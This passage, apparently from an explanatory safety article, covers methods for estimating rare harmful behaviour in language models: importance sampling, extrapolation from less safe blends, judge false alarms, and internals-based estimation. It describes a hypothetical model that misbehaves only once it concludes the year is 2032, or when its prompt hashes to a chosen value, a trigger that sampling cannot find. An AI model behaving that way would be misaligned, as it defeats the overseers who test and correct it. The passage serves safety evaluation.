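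With only 128 weighted replies per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability (about 1.2 orders of magnitude). If the true rate is 1 in 100 million, the tester could report anything from 0.07 to 15 in 100 million. That is accurate enough to tell such an event from one with a probability of 1 in 100,000, but not to tell whether a repair has halved the rate.

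Modes can be missed here too, because a variant can learn to produce the event in only a few of the possible ways. The program by Yang and colleagues tracks the effective sample size and keeps the variant closer to the original model when the weights become unstable, but they acknowledge that this check can't detect a missed mode.

Their events had an easy training signal, the probability of the target token, but real failures usually have no such signal. For an agent that deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. A signal that rewards too many harmless replies only wastes trials, but one that misses some routes to the failure can make the estimate too low.

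### Extrapolating from less safe variants

Importance sampling uses a less safe variant of the model as its proposal distribution. In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed using such a variant to extrapolate instead. They blend it with the original model in different proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and keep the blends with rates below 50%. The logarithm of the rate fell roughly linearly as the share of the original model rose, so they extend the line to 100% to estimate the original model's rate. DeepMind's failure predictor for the humanoid similarly learned from weaker versions of an agent.

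Suppose a blend with 50% of the original complies one time in 10, and a blend with 70% complies one time in 100. The rate falls tenfold for every 20 points, so extending the straight line gives about 3 in 10,000 for the original. If the rate actually falls twice as fast over the last 30 points, the true rate is 1 in 100,000, about 30 times lower. Sampling more replies would not correct this error. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere.

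They tested the method on a small model, Qwen 3 4B, using requests it had not complied with in any of 100 replies. The task was to identify which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 replies. The extrapolation did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling.

The score for this task measures only how well a method ranks the prompts. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave the score unchanged, so the result doesn't show that the estimated rates are right. The importance sampling in the comparison also used the less safe variant without tuning it, whereas Angell and colleagues had tuned their proposal to stabilise the weights. Extrapolation looks like a good way to choose which prompts to test for longer, but its error in estimating the rate has not yet been measured.

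### When the judge makes mistakes

A simulator can measure exactly whether two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, but deciding whether a language model's reply is harmful takes judgement. Testers usually use another language model to classify the replies because people can't read millions of them.

Suppose the true rate of harmful replies is 1 in a million, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. The measured rate will then be about 1 in 1,000. The tester could subtract the judge's error rate, but estimating it precisely enough to get the final answer within 10% would require running the judge on about 100 billion replies known to be harmless.

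Importance sampling doesn't remove the problem, because it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge flags a reply, whether or not the flag is correct. Suppose the original model nearly always refuses and the variant refuses half the time, so a refusal has a weight of about 2. In a test of 1,000 weighted replies, the judge has about a 40% chance of wrongly flagging at least one refusal. Each such mistake adds 2 in 1,000 to the estimate, which is 2,000 times the true rate. In the other 60% of tests, the estimate may look fine.

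The best remedy is for people to check the flagged replies. In a plain test of a million replies, that means reading about 1,000 false alarms to find one real failure. A weighted test has fewer replies to read, and the ones with the largest weights matter most. Harmful replies that the judge misses are harder to deal with, because nobody reads them. If the judge misses a fifth of them at random, the estimate is only a fifth too low. But Angell and colleagues point out that a capable enough model could produce harm that the judge doesn't recognise at all.

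False alarms could also explain part of the rise from 1.6% to 74%. With 10,000 replies per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would find a "harmful" reply to about 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The judge's error rate was probably lower than that. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B had any flagged reply, so the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's harmless replies. If the same limit applies to Llama-3.1-8B and the mistakes are spread evenly, at least two-thirds of the requests got a truly harmful reply. But the judge may make more mistakes on one model's style than on another's.

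### Larger models and longer runs

Most of these tests used small models because checking an estimate takes far more computation than making it. For the single-token events alone, Yang and colleagues needed about 25 million passes through a model, each on a batch of 128 sequences. Their savings were generally smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2, though two models are too few to show a trend with model size. Importance sampling over replies also requires a modified copy of the model and the exact probability of every token, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

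Length may be a bigger obstacle, because the ratios multiply over the tokens of a reply as they do over the steps of a long simulation. Replies in the study by Yang and colleagues had at most 50 tokens, and the savings held up well between 10 and 50 tokens. Models that reason before they answer can write thousands of tokens, and the weight has to include the reasoning even if the judge reads only the answer.

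An agent that works in many steps also receives text it didn't write, such as a user's next message or the output of a program. The tester can leave that text unbiased but still needs a realistic source for it. For conversations, Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user, which again risks a wrong nominal distribution. They give the formula for conversations of several turns but tested only single replies.

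### Estimating from the model's internals

Importance sampling over prompts can't give a useful estimate unless it finds a prompt that makes the model fail. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Hilton (2025) gave an example where that may be impossible. A model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. A tester could change the dates in the newspaper articles the model reads, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit. If no test prompt leads the model to conclude that it is 2032, every sampling method will estimate the probability of failure as zero.

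Cryptography provides a more formal version of the argument. A hash function turns text into a string of digits and is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. If a model misbehaved only when its prompt hashed to a long string of zeros, no practical search would find a prompt that triggers the failure.

Hilton hopes to avoid the search by examining the model's internals. Suppose the model misbehaves only when three internal checks are all positive, and each is positive for one prompt in 1,000. If the checks are independent, the failure probability is one in a billion. A tester who has found this structure can estimate each rate from 100,000 ordinary prompts and multiply the three rates to get the failure probability with a relative error of about 17%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 30 billion prompts for the same precision. But if the three checks were always positive together, the true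 failure probability would be 1 in 1,000 rather than one in a billion.

So far the experiments favour sampling. In the original comparison, importance sampling outperformed quadratic logit decomposition, a simple alternative that uses only the model's last layer. Hilton and colleagues have since turned to theory. They conjecture that a method that analyses a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling, provided it is given the relevant structure. By October 2025, they had shown an advantage over sampling for a one-layer network with random, untrained weights. Hilton expects trained networks to be much harder because they contain far more structure to find.

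The main reason to continue is that developers could use a successful method in training. Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which finds failing prompts and trains the model on them, so it can't remove a failure that no search has found. With an estimate based on the model's internals, developers could in principle detect such a failure and train against it without anyone having written the prompt that triggers it.
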